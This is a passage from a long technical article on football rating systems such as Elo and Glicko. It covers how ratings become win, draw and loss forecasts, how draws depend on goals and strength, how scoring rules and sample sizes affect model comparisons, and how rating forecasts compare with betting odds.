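Szczecinski argues against forecasting with the same model that produced the ratings, because the draw rule behind the Elo update is unrealistic and because the ratings contain error that would call for a correction even in a sport without draws.

Some teams have ratings that are too high because they have been lucky, and others have ratings that are too low because they have been unlucky. When the estimated gap between two teams is large, luck has probably contributed to it, and the real gap is on average smaller. If the errors and the true strengths both follow normal curves, the average real gap is the estimated gap divided by

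1 + (variance of rating errors)/(variance of true strengths)

In Szczecinski's simulation of 30 players, the true strengths had a standard deviation of about 123 points. With K = 20, the typical rating error was 42 points, so an estimated gap of 100 points corresponded to an average real gap of 90. With K = 60, the typical error was 72 points, and the same estimated gap corresponded to an average real gap of only 74.

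The real gap also remains uncertain, which pulls the forecast a little closer to even. A forecaster can make both corrections by widening the scale. The simulated results fitted best with a scale 13% wider than nominal at K = 20 and 45% wider at K = 60. If the nominal scale is 400, the wider scales are 452 and 580, and a 100-point gap gives an expected score of 0.62 at K = 20 and 0.60 at K = 60, instead of 0.64. The correction made no visible difference to log loss at K = 20 but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 at K = 60. The best value for home advantage also fell slightly relative to the scale.

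To make this correction, the forecaster keeps the finished ratings fixed and fits a scale, a home advantage and a draw parameter to earlier results. Putting the wider scale into the Elo update would only stretch the ratings and bring the problem back.

In a further simulation with draws, most of the improvement came from the conversion. Szczecinski ran an ordinary Elo update with K = 20 that ignored home advantage. Forecasts from the update's own implicit model had a log loss of 1.118, and fitting a separate forecasting model reduced it to 0.987. Also replacing the Elo update with one that used the correct draw parameter and home advantage reduced it only to 0.984. Knowing the players' true strengths would have given 0.976.

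Szczecinski and Djebbi's Premier League results agree with this. Across the ten seasons, the ordinary Elo update followed by Davidson's model with ν = 1 had an average log loss of 0.98, the same as when the update also used ν = 1. Szczecinski concludes that the gains he and Roatis had earlier credited to better rating algorithms came mostly from better forecasting formulas.

### The test on FIFA's ranking

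Szczecinski took the same approach to forecasting from FIFA's published ratings. He set aside roughly the first 2,000 of the 5,719 men's internationals played from June 2018 to July 2024, fitted the forecasting models to the next 2,000 (November 2020 to November 2022), and scored the forecasts on the remaining 1,700 or so.

The coupled model takes its probabilities directly from the rating update. The two middle models in the table use simple formulas based on how often each result occurred, and the last model estimates all three parameters together. The scale is the one in Davidson's formula, and home advantage is in FIFA points.

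| Forecasting model | Draw parameter ν | Scale | Home advantage | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled to FIFA's update | 2 | 300 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Draws set from past frequencies | 0.56 | 470 | 0 | 0.904 |
| Home advantage added | 0.56 | 470 | 149 | 0.894 |
| All three parameters fitted | 0.74 | 301 | 108 | 0.891 |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from the first step, which replaced the draw rule and adjusted the scale to match. Home advantage accounted for most of the rest. Fitting all the parameters together added only 0.003, so a forecaster can get most of the benefit from a few averages and simple arithmetic.

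The coupled model is a weak baseline, and Szczecinski himself describes it as a straw man. When two equally rated teams meet, it gives a 50% chance of a draw. The fitted model gives a 25% chance of a draw, 52% of a home win and 23% of an away win. If the home team is rated 200 FIFA points higher, the coupled model gives a 47% chance of a home win, 43% of a draw and 10% of an away win, while the fitted model gives 76%, 17% and 7%.

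A forecaster could do almost as well as the coupled model without any ratings. In Szczecinski and Roatis's data, home teams won 51% of their matches, drew 22% and lost 27%. Giving every match those same three probabilities would produce a log loss of about 1.03. The fall from 0.998 to 0.891 is therefore better evidence that a bad draw rule does harm than that any particular replacement is good.

The fitted draw parameter is higher than the one calculated from the overall share of draws because that calculation treats all matches as if the teams were equal. Many internationals are mismatches, which seldom end in draws, so the overall share is lower than the share between equal teams.

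The fitted scale is also narrower than rating noise would suggest. With ν = 0.74, accurate ratings would need a scale of about 438, and noisy ratings would need a wider one. The best fit was 301, which treats each FIFA gap as about 45% larger than the published ratings show. The published gaps were too small because most teams had not played enough matches for their ratings to spread to the proper levels. A separate forecasting scale fitted to past results can correct gaps that are too wide or too narrow, but the best scale will change as the ratings settle, so a forecaster should refit it from time to time.

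### Why draws depend on goals

The conversions so far give the same draw probability to any two matches with the same total gap. But two evenly matched cautious teams are more likely to draw than two evenly matched attacking teams, because their scores are less likely to differ when there are fewer goals.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin illustrate this with equal teams whose goals arrive randomly and independently. If each team averages 1.1 goals, the chance of a draw is 29.1%. If each averages 1.6, it is 23.4%. The chances of the individual scores explain the fall:

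| Score | 1.1 goals per team | 1.6 goals per team |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| 1–1 | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| 2–2 | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| 3–3 or higher | 0.6% | 2.2% |

As scoring rises, high-scoring draws become more common, but not enough to offset the drop in goalless draws. In Davidson's model, the draw parameter ν is about 0.82 for the low-scoring case and 0.61 for the high-scoring one. A single value for all leagues will therefore predict too few draws in low-scoring leagues and too many in high-scoring ones. Fitting ν separately for each league removes part of this error. Accounting for differences between matches in the same league requires a forecast of goals.

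Shelopugin and Sirotkin put such a forecast into a modified Glicko model and fitted its parameters for each of 253 leagues. On average, each extra expected goal in the match multiplies the weight of a draw by about 0.61. For equal teams on neutral ground, the chance of a draw is 28% in a match with an average number of expected goals and 19% in a match with one more. The chance falls more steeply than in the example with random goals, perhaps because mismatches tend to have more expected goals as well as fewer draws.

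Removing the effect of expected goals on draws and home advantage raised log loss by 0.002 on 311,152 later club matches, compared with 0.010 when home advantage was removed altogether. Expected goals therefore add some information that the ratings lack, but much less than home advantage does.

### Do stronger teams draw more often?

The strength of the two teams might also affect draws even when the gap between them is the same. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, developed a model for this in chess, where strong players make fewer mistakes and draw more often. If θ is a player's strength in units of about 174 rating points, the weights without any advantage for the first move are

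- win for player i: e^(θ_i)
- draw: e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)
- win for player j: e^(θ_j)

where m is the average of the two strengths. When β₁ is 0, this is Davidson's model with ν = e^(β₀). When β₁ is positive, draws become more common as both players get stronger. The overall level of the ratings then matters, unlike in ordinary Elo, because adding 200 points to everyone would raise the forecast number of draws.

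Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019 and estimated β₁ at 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Two equal players of average strength draw 23.8% of the time if neither has the advantage of moving first. For two players both about 350 points stronger, the formula gives 28.4%. The article prints 48.9%, which does not follow from its own equation and estimates.

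The model also lets the advantage of moving first grow with strength, as home advantage might in football. The evidence for this is weaker. White's share of decisive games rises only from 54.5% for average players to 55.4% for the stronger pair, and the 95% interval for the effect extends to zero. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) also finds Glickman's preliminary chart of master games unconvincing on this point.

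The strength of the two sides seems to affect the chance of a draw far less in football than in chess, although Glickman suggests that the model would suit football. In Shelopugin and Sirotkin's football version, the average estimate corresponding to β₁ is only 0.009. Making both sides about 350 points stronger multiplies the weight of a draw by 1.27 with the chess estimate and by 1.02 with the football one. For equal football teams on neutral ground, the football estimate would raise the chance of a draw from 28.1% to about 28.5%.

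## Scoring forecasts and setting up a fair comparison

One result is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because a team with a 26% chance still wins about one match in four. Judging a forecaster requires many matches, a scoring rule that turns each forecast and its result into a number, and a test that sets every model the same task.

### One forecast under four scores

In the previous section, Davidson's model gave a home team a 46% chance of beating an equally rated visitor, with 28% for a draw and 26% for an away win. Call these probabilities p_H, p_D and p_A. Let a_H, a_D and a_A equal 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the other two. For a single match,

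RPS = ½[(p_H − a_H)² + (p_H + p_D − a_H − a_D)²]

Brier score = (p_H − a_H)² + (p_D − a_D)² + (p_A − a_A)²

Log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 0.46 for a home win, 0.28 for a draw and 0.26 for an away win. If the home team wins, the ranked probability score (RPS) is ½(0.54² + 0.26²) = 0.180, the Brier score is 0.54² + 0.28² + 0.26² = 0.438, and the log loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.777. A fourth measure, the hit rate or accuracy, is the share of matches in which the result forecast as most likely happened.

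| Result | RPS | Brier score | Log loss | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.180 | 0.438 | 0.777 | Yes |
| Draw | 0.140 | 0.798 | 1.273 | No |
| Away win | 0.380 | 0.838 | 1.347 | No |

RPS, the Brier score and log loss are all strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best average score only by giving the probabilities they believe. The hit rate lacks this property. *WorldCupArena* (2026), a test of language models on football forecasts, points out that the hit rate treats 45% and 90% forecasts of the same result alike.

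Suppose the true chances in a long series of matches are always 46/28/26. One forecaster gives those figures and another gives 90/6/4. Both have a hit rate of 46%, but their average log losses are 1.06 and 1.67. The overconfident forecaster would do better by giving each result a probability of one-third, which always scores 1.10.

The hit rate also barely depends on draw probabilities. In Davidson's model with ν below 1, a draw is never the most likely result, so every draw counts as a miss. Changing ν from 0.1 to 0.9 would not change the hit rate.

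For these reasons, the hit rate can rank models differently from the proper scores. In the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, entrants trained models on more than 216,000 past matches and forecast 206 new ones. According to figures in *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, an entry that used Bradley–Terry and Poisson models got 111 results right and had an RPS of 0.2087. A machine learning entry got 108 right but had a better RPS, 0.2063.

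### The dispute over RPS

Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), argued that a rule for scoring football forecasts should treat a home win, a draw and an away win as ordered. If the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal to draw but two to win. So if two forecasts give a home win the same probability, the one that puts the rest on the draw is closer to a home win than the one that puts it on the away win. They reviewed nine earlier studies and found that none had used a scoring rule that took this order into account.

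Constantinou and Fenton backed the argument with five invented matches, each with two forecasts and a result. In the published version of one, the home team wins after forecasts of 60/25/15 and 60/15/25 (home/draw/away percentages). The Brier score and log loss are the same for both forecasts, but the RPS is 0.091 for the first and 0.111 for the second. In the most contentious example, the home team wins after forecasts of 57/33/10 and 60/20/20. The RPS slightly favours 57/33/10, although it gave the home win a smaller chance. They defended this by arguing that 57/33/10 is better for a gambler who bets that the home team will not lose, because it gives that outcome a 90% chance rather than 80%.

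Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that one result cannot show which forecast was better. After a home win, 100/0/0 scores better than 90/10/0. But if the true chances are 90/10/0, then 100/0/0 is the worse forecast, because it rules out a draw, which will eventually happen. The gambler's bet has only two outcomes, so Wheatcroft would score a separate two-way forecast for it. Wheatcroft also objected that RPS favours 57/33/10 over 60/20/20 even when a home win is certain, and argued that only the probability given to the actual result should count, because a home win reveals almost nothing about how likely a draw had been.

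Wheatcroft then tested how well each score identifies the better forecaster. The simulation drew results from probabilities based on bookmakers' odds for more than 30,000 English matches, and compared those true probabilities with slightly wrong ones. Log loss picked out the true probabilities most often. The Brier score came second and RPS last when the wrong probabilities were very close to the true ones, but the two did about equally well when the difference was larger.

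Statistical theory predicts the success of log loss here. If one of two forecasters has the true probabilities, the difference between their total log losses is the log of the likelihood ratio, the most powerful statistic for deciding between two fully specified hypotheses. But every football model is wrong to some degree, and proper scores can then differ in which errors they penalize more. Wheatcroft left this case for later work.

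MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that the Brier score is easy to analyse and has a maximum, whereas log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens. But the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the probability between the results that did not happen. After a win, a win/draw/loss forecast of 50/30/20 gets a better Brier score than 55/45/0, although the second forecast gave the win a higher chance.

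The formulas show why the choice matters for draws. The second bracket in the RPS formula is simply the error on the away win with its sign reversed, so

RPS = ½[(p_H − a_H)² + (p_A − a_A)²]

Brier score = 2 × RPS + (p_D − a_D)²

RPS has no separate term for the draw, so a bad draw rule affects it less than it affects log loss or the Brier score. Suppose two equal teams draw 25% of the time and each win 37.5%, but a forecaster uses Elo's implicit rule and gives the draw 50% and each win 25%. The mistake raises the average RPS by about 7%, log loss by 12% and the Brier score by 14%.

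Many studies now report several scores. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of the Italian league, uses RPS as its main measure and also reports the other two. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) adds log loss because of Wheatcroft's objection. Elo forecasts handle draws poorly, so comparing them on RPS alone could miss part of the problem.

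### Scores from different papers

Researchers use the same names for different formulas. The table uses the common versions to score two forecasts of a match that ended in a home win, first the 46/28/26 forecast and then one that gives each result a one-third chance.

| Score | Version | 46/28/26 | One-third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | Halved | 0.180 | 0.278 |
| RPS | Not halved | 0.359 | 0.556 |
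| Brier score | Summed over three results | 0.438 | 0.667 |
| Brier score | Halved | 0.219 | 0.333 |
| Brier score | Divided by three | 0.146 | 0.222 |
| Log loss | Natural logarithm | 0.777 | 1.099 |
| Log loss | Logarithm to base 2 | 1.120 | 1.585 |
| Log loss | Average of three yes-or-no losses | 0.469 | 0.637 |

Papers calculate the same scores differently. Csurilla and Csató divide the Brier score by three and multiply RPS by 100. MacKay halves the Brier score. Wheatcroft does not halve RPS and uses base-2 logarithms. Shelopugin and Sirotkin treat each match as three yes-or-no questions (home win, draw, away win) and average the three log losses. Their models score about 0.58 on club matches, whereas the usual formula gives about 0.93 or more. This difference comes from the formula and does not indicate better forecasts.

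A paper's reported scores sometimes do not match its printed formula. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* defines the Brier score as a sum over three results but reports 0.159 for its best model, along with a log loss of 0.993. That log loss would normally come with a summed Brier score of about 0.59. The 0.159 is probably the squared error of the expected score instead.

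The same scoring formula gives different values on different sets of matches because some matches are easier to forecast. One of Shelopugin and Sirotkin's goal models had a log loss of 0.584 on club matches and 0.518 on matches between national teams, probably because internationals include more mismatches. MacKay concludes that scores from different tournaments cannot be compared fairly. Models can be compared safely only when they forecast the same matches.

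### Running the comparison

Each forecast should use only earlier matches, both for the ratings and for settings such as K and the draw parameter. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* warns against ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the matches and so lets a model learn from games played after the one it is forecasting. It cites a study that used this method and reported 99.56% accuracy, whereas most studies of three-way forecasts report between 45% and 55%.

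The Italian study used a rolling test. It fixed the general settings using 2,280 matches from six seasons. Before each fortnight of the next seven seasons, it refitted the model to all earlier matches and forecast that fortnight's results. It scored the 2,660 forecasts only once. A researcher who tries 20 values of K on the test matches and reports the best one has fitted K to those matches, even if each forecast used only earlier results.

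Shelopugin and Sirotkin instead kept their pre-2021 settings fixed throughout the test but updated the ratings after every match. Either design is fair if all the models get the same treatment.

The models should also forecast the same matches. If one model lacks data for some clubs, the researcher should drop those clubs' matches for every model, because missing data may be concentrated among weaker clubs. The forecasts should have the same deadline, since a forecast made on the morning of a match can use news that wasn't available in August. All the models should forecast the same result, usually the score after 90 minutes, because extra time turns some draws into wins.

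A naive baseline, which gives every match the same probabilities based on how often each result occurred in earlier matches, shows how much a model adds. For a forecasting contest on the 2010 World Cup, MacKay reports that giving each result a probability of one-third scores 0.333 on the halved Brier score, and using past frequencies scores about 0.327. MacKay won the contest with 0.298, only 9% better than past frequencies. Small differences between good models are therefore normal, and a model that cannot beat the baseline adds no useful information about the teams.

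The next step is to subtract one model's score from the other's for each match and average the differences. Pairing the scores removes much of the luck. Suppose one model gives 46/28/26 and another gives 50/27/23. An away win instead of a home win raises the first model's RPS by 0.20 and the second's by 0.27. The difference between the models changes by only 0.07, from 0.028 in favour of the second to 0.042 in favour of the first.

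The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the match differences divided by the square root of the number of matches. A paired bootstrap gives a similar measure of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the matches with replacement and recalculating the average. Both methods treat matches as independent unless the researcher groups related ones. Csurilla and Csató group matches between the same two clubs in a season, because misjudging either club's strength affects both forecasts.

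### Checking calibration

An average score does not show what kind of mistakes a model makes. To check calibration, a researcher groups the forecasts into bins, such as home-win chances of 40% to 50%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of home wins. Chance alone causes some mismatch. In a bin of 100 matches with a true home-win probability of 46%, the observed share has a standard error of about five percentage points.

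Good calibration is not enough, because the naive baseline can be well calibrated while treating every match alike. MacKay shows how to split the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose the matches fall into two equal groups, and home teams win 66% of the first and 26% of the second. A forecast of 46% for every match scores 0.248. Forecasting 66% for the first group and 26% for the second scores 0.208, because resolution lowers the score by 0.040. An overconfident forecaster who separates the groups equally well but gives 76% and 16% scores 0.218, because calibration error adds 0.010.

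A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups, for example by overrating one league and underrating another. Shelopugin and Sirotkin check groups by comparing the average actual score with the average expected score. The standard error for a group of n matches is about 0.44/√n, or 0.044 for 100 matches. In international club matches after 2020, the average absolute error across 142 leagues was 0.042, and chance alone would give about 0.040. The error exceeded two standard errors in 4.2% of the leagues, which is about the share expected by chance, so singling out the worst leagues would have been misleading.

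The groups should depend only on facts available before kick-off. *WorldCupArena* reports results separately for balanced matches, heavy favourites and knockout games, which meet this condition, but also for matches that finished with at most one goal, which can only be identified afterwards. In the earlier example of random goals, where the favourite averages 2.5 goals and its opponent 0.5, the favourite wins 81% of all matches but only 62.5% of those with at most one goal, so a perfectly calibrated forecast would look overconfident in that group.

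### How many matches a comparison needs

In Csurilla and Csató's comparison of two models on 600 European club matches, the average RPS difference was 0.00195 and its standard error was 0.00297. The difference was only about two-thirds of a standard error, so the sign could easily be due to luck. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of matches. If the average difference stayed the same, reaching two standard errors would take

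600 × (2 × 0.00297 / 0.00195)² ≈ 5,600 matches

This is almost 15 Premier League seasons. If the true difference were 0.00195, a new study of that size would find a difference of at least two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance would require about 10,900 matches.

The 600-match figures imply that the per-match RPS difference has a standard deviation of about 0.073. The next table uses that value to show how large an average difference must be to reach two standard errors.

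| Matches | Example | RPS difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | World Cup with 32 teams | 0.018 |
| 206 | 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge | 0.010 |
| 380 | One Premier League season | 0.0075 |
| 1,900 | Five Premier League seasons | 0.0033 |
| 5,600 | Almost 15 Premier League seasons | 0.0019 |

These thresholds are approximate because the standard deviation is smaller for models with similar forecasts, though such models are no easier to separate. For yes-or-no forecasts, MacKay shows that the standard error of the difference in Brier scores is at most δ/√n, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasters' probabilities and n is the number of matches. If one forecaster has the true probabilities, the other's average score is worse by δ². For that difference to reach two standard errors takes up to 4/δ² matches, which is 400 when the forecasts differ by 10 percentage points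 and about 4,400 when they differ by 3.

A single tournament is therefore a poor test of good models. In *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) studied a contest in which 57 entrants forecast all 64 matches. The researchers simulated the tournament 100,000 times, treating the winner's forecasts as the true probabilities. Even with the true probabilities, that entrant won only 28% of the simulated contests and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning. When the researchers instead treated the third-placed entrant's forecasts as true, that entrant won only 6% of the contests and would have needed about 1,024 matches for the same chance.

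When only first place in a contest matters, entrants who are behind near the end may do better by submitting extreme forecasts than by reporting the probabilities they believe, even under a proper score. MacKay won the 2010 contest by 0.002 and said the win was probably luck. As a rule of thumb, a reliable win needs a margin of about 0.02.

One season or tournament can expose a bad model, such as one that gives equal teams a 50% chance of a draw, but it can rarely show which of two good models is better. The gap of 0.0024 between the two entries in the 2017 challenge is about a quarter of the minimum in the table for 206 matches, so neither their RPS order nor their hit-rate order is reliable. A small sample also cannot prove that two models are equally good, so a study that finds no significant difference should give a confidence interval to show how large an advantage either model might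 still have.

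## How Elo compares with betting odds

Bookmakers' odds are the benchmark football forecasters most often try to beat, usually without success. A bookmaker who misjudges a match loses money to bettors who judged it better, and their bets push the odds towards greater accuracy. Newspaper tipsters face no such penalty, and Wunderlich and Memmert cite research in which tipsters did worse than a rule of always picking the home team. Odds are only a practical upper limit on forecast accuracy, because nobody knows the true probabilities and the odds contain at least one well-documented bias.

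### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.50 on a home win, 4.20 on a draw and 6.25 on an away win. If the odds were fair, the probability of each result would be 1 divided by its odds, which gives 66.7%, 23.8% and 16.0%. These add up to 106.5%, and the extra 6.5 points are the bookmaker's margin. In Wunderlich and Memmert's data on nearly 15,000 European club matches, the average total was 106.4%.

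The basic method removes the margin by dividing each figure by the total, which gives 62.6%, 22.4% and 15.0%. This assumes that the bookmaker takes the same proportion from every bet. In practice, bettors tend to lose more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. The basic method therefore tends to slightly overestimate outsiders' chances of winning.

Several methods correct for this. The power method raises each inverse odds figure to the same power and chooses the power that makes the results sum to 1. Shin's method assumes that some bettors have inside information and that the bookmaker shortens the odds on outsiders as protection. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, proposed a third method, which assumes that the bookmaker wants to be equally confident of making a profit on each result.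 If x is the inverse of the odds, the probability is

p = x − z√(1 − x)

where z is the number that makes the three probabilities sum to 1. The table applies all four methods to the example.

| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.6% | 22.4% | 15.0% |
| Shin | 64.0% | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| Power | 64.7% | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| Equal confidence | 65.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% |

If the power method is right about this match, a bettor loses an average of 3% of the stake on the favourite and 13% on the outsider. The basic method implies a loss of 6% on either.

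Goto and colleagues compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons, using odds from five bookmakers. Their equal-confidence method had the best log loss at three of the five, and the power method was best at Bet365 and William Hill. The differences were very small. Replacing the basic method with the best alternative lowered log loss by 0.0013 at Interwetten, where it helped most, and by only 0.0002 at Pinnacle.

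They also measured the bias directly, by raising the inverse odds to a power fitted to past results and then rescaling them to sum to 1. A power of 1 would mean no bias, and the fitted values ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. The bias seems to affect draws less than wins by outsiders. The methods that correct for it tended to forecast too few draws, while the number forecast by the basic method did not differ significantly from the actual number at any of the five bookmakers.

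The basic method is good enough for comparing betting odds with Elo. If it distorts the comparison, it slightly understates how much more accurate the odds are.

### The founding study

Most later work on Elo forecasts in football builds on a study by Hvattum and Arntzen. They tested forecasts of English league matches, including the lower divisions, from 2000–01 to 2007–08, after training the models on previous seasons. They turned rating gaps into probabilities with the ordered logit regression described earlier.

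Their first version of Elo used only results, with K = 20. The second also used goals and set

K = 10 × (1 + N)

where N is the winning margin. A draw therefore has a K of 10, a one-goal win 20 and a three-goal win 40.

They compared the two versions with six benchmarks:

- equal probabilities for the three results
- the frequencies of the three results in past matches
- two regression models based on work by John Goddard, which forecast from many separate measures of a team's past performance
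- probabilities from the average odds of several bookmakers
- probabilities from the highest odds available on each result

Both versions of Elo were significantly more accurate than the first four benchmarks and significantly less accurate than the two based on odds. The win over Goddard's models is more surprising, because a single rating gap summarised a team's history better than a long list of variables did. A related model by Goddard and a colleague had more than 30 significant variables, such as win ratios over different periods and the results of recent home and away matches.

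Hvattum and Arntzen also tested the forecasts as a guide to betting, using three staking plans: a fixed stake on every bet, a stake set so that every winning bet returned the same amount, and the Kelly system, which sets the stake by the size of the supposed advantage. Heino and Sillanpää (2013), in *Forecasting football match results*, cite the study as evidence that no published statistical model had consistently beaten the market.

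### Ratings updated from odds

Wunderlich and Memmert repeated the comparison on four top European leagues and the European club competitions, and added a new kind of rating. Their odds-based Elo makes its forecasts in the usual way, but in the update it replaces the actual score S with the expected score implied by the odds:

S = P(home win) + ½P(draw)

In the example above, the basic probabilities give the home team an expected score of 0.738. Suppose its Elo rating gap, including home advantage, implies only 0.70. Wunderlich and Memmert chose K = 175, so the home team gains 175 × (0.738 − 0.70) = 6.6 points, whatever the result of the match. With K = 14, which they chose for the results-based version, an ordinary Elo rating would rise by 4.2 points after a win and fall by 2.8 after a draw or 9.8 after a defeat.

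K can be so much larger because luck affects the odds far less than it affects a single result, so a large K mainly helps the rating follow the market.

The next table gives the scores for the last five seasons, about 7,500 matches. The published losses must be in base-2 logarithms, because a natural log loss of 1.38 would be worse than giving every result a one-third chance. The second column converts them to natural logarithms.

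| Forecast | Published loss | Natural log loss | Share of the gap between Elo and the odds closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results-based Elo | 1.403 | 0.973 | 0% |
| Goal-based Elo | 1.401 | 0.971 | 10% |
| Odds-based Elo | 1.391 | 0.964 | 50% |
| Betting odds | 1.380 | 0.956 | 100% |

The difference between each row of the table and the next is statistically significant. Wunderlich and Memmert chose the K values that gave the best scores on the test matches themselves, which slightly overstates the accuracy of all three Elo versions. Results-based Elo scored between 1.403 and 1.404 for every K they tried from 10 to 20, so better tuning would not have brought its score close to that of the odds. Odds-based Elo still beat the goal-based version significantly with K as low as 30 or as high as 400.

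The market's lead is modest in absolute terms. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results was 38.4% for the odds and 37.8% for results-based Elo. If about 46% of league matches are home wins, 26% draws and 28% away wins, a baseline that forecasts those frequencies for every match would have a log loss of about 1.06. On that rough assumption, Elo achieves about 85% of the odds' improvement over the baseline.

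Wunderlich and Memmert conclude that the odds before a match measure the teams' strength better than the result does. The odds estimate the probability of every possible outcome, and the result is only one of those outcomes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the odds for one match already reflect many earlier results and whatever else bettors know. Still, it shows that past scores, at least as Elo uses them, leave out lasting information about how good a team is.

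Wunderlich and Memmert illustrate the difference with two cases, picked because they were striking. Borussia Dortmund had been among the best teams in Germany but were bottom of the league in February 2015. Their results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, while their odds-based rating had hardly moved. Dortmund recovered and finished second and third in the next two seasons. When Leicester City unexpectedly won the Premier League in 2015–16, their results-based rating rose by about 130 points and their odds-based rating by about 60. They finished twelfth the following year. In both cases, bookmakers and bettors treated much of the run as luck.

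### What the market can know and Elo cannot

Odds-based Elo recovers about half of the market's lead, and it can only store information about a team's general strength. The other half must come mostly from things that the rating leaves out:

- **Line-ups and injuries.** Bettors can react when a team loses its goalkeeper or rests its best players.
- **Motivation.** One team may need a win to avoid relegation while the other has nothing left to play for.
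- **The schedule.** A team may be tired from a cup match or have one coming up that matters more.
- **Changes at the club.** Bettors can take account of a new manager or a signing before the first match.
- **The quality of recent performances.** A team may have lost despite creating the better chances.

The last two can affect a team's strength for months, so odds-based Elo picks up part of their effect from earlier odds. It misses news that concerns only the next match, and the latest result, which affects the rating only through the odds for the team's following match.

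Ordinary Elo also can't account for information about a single match, such as which players are absent. If absences make a team 50 points weaker for one match, its expected score against an equal opponent falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Betting odds can include this adjustment and drop it the next week. Elo overrates the team for that match and, if the team loses, lowers its rating as if the decline were lasting.

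The best direct evidence on line-ups comes from Arntzen and Hvattum, who rated individual players and averaged the ratings of each team's starting eleven. Forecasts that used both these averages and Elo ratings were significantly better than forecasts that used either alone. Other additions have helped less. Heino and Sillanpää found only modest gains from adding information beyond league results, including the distance between the two teams' grounds, to an Elo model for the Premier League.

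Part of the remaining gap may come from converting ratings into probabilities rather than from a difference in information. Odds-based Elo needs an ordered logit for this step, which the odds don't require. Goto and colleagues found that an ordered logit given the odds themselves had a log loss about 0.004 higher than their one-parameter formula. The gap between odds-based Elo and the odds is 0.008, so the conversion could account for a sizeable part of it.

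### How close a more elaborate rating gets

Some studies have found that ratings come closer to the market in accuracy. Heino and Sillanpää gave each team its own home advantage as well as a rating, and found that their model was about as accurate as the average odds. But they tested it on a single league, with 380 matches a season, and such a test can easily miss a small difference. The results of Hvattum and Arntzen (and of Wunderlich and Memmert) deserve more weight, because both studies found a significant gap between ratings and odds across several divisions or leagues.

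A more recent paper, *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, extends Glicko with features including winning margins, match statistics and shocks between seasons. It uses 3,040 Premier League matches from 2008–09 to 2015–16, with the last three seasons (1,140 matches) kept for the final test. The best version's RPS was 2.23% worse than the market's and its log loss 1.35% worse.

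| Forecast | Published Brier score | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Glicko-2 | 0.1654 | 0.2060 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive Glicko-2 | 0.1587 | 0.2041 | 0.993 |
| Market | 0.1543 | 0.1996 | 0.980 |
| Share of the gap to the market closed | 61% | 31% | 30% |

The Brier column is probably the squared error of the expected score, because the printed three-result formula would give a far higher number. Even dividing that formula by three would leave about 0.20. On the expected-score measure, a fixed forecast of 46% win, 28% draw and 26% loss scores 0.17 when those are the true chances, so 0.159 is believable for a good model. The study also describes the Brier results as a "rating-level evaluation", separate from the forecasts of wins, draws and losses.

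The additions close 61% of the gap between standard Glicko-2 and the market on the published Brier score, but only about 30% on the RPS and log loss, which test the actual forecasts. Home advantage probably explains much of the difference. Adding it to standard Glicko-2 improved the Brier score by 2.6% but left the RPS and log loss unchanged, presumably because the ordered logit had already allowed for it.

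The market's lead in RPS is 0.0045. If the differences between matches vary as much as they did in Csurilla and Csató's comparison, a lead of 0.0043 over 1,140 matches would equal two standard errors. The lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The final season in the data ended in 2016, ten years before the study appeared, and betting markets and the statistics available to forecasters may have changed since then.

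### Claims of betting profit

Some researchers test a rating by betting with it, but profit is not the same as accuracy. Wunderlich and Memmert give the example of a model that gives the away team a 100% chance of winning every match. Its forecasts would be terrible, but it would make money if the odds generally underrated away teams. An accurate model can also lose money, because its forecasts have to beat the market's by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. In the earlier example, a bet on the away team at 6.25 is profitable only if the team's true chance is above 16%. The four conversion methods give estimates between 13.5% and 15%. A forecaster who correctly estimated 15.5% would be more accurate than the market but would still lose money on average by betting.

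Constantinou and Fenton (2013) made the best-known claim of profit from a simple rating in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*. They tested their pi-ratings, which use goal margins and rate each team separately at home and away, on five Premier League seasons. In each match they placed an imaginary £1 bet on the result with the highest ratings-based probability relative to the odds.

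| Season | Bets | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 372 | −£33.69 |
| 2008–09 | 378 | +£60.16 |
| 2009–10 | 380 | −£24.62 |
| 2010–11 | 377 | +£19.41 |
| 2011–12 | 380 | +£36.36 |
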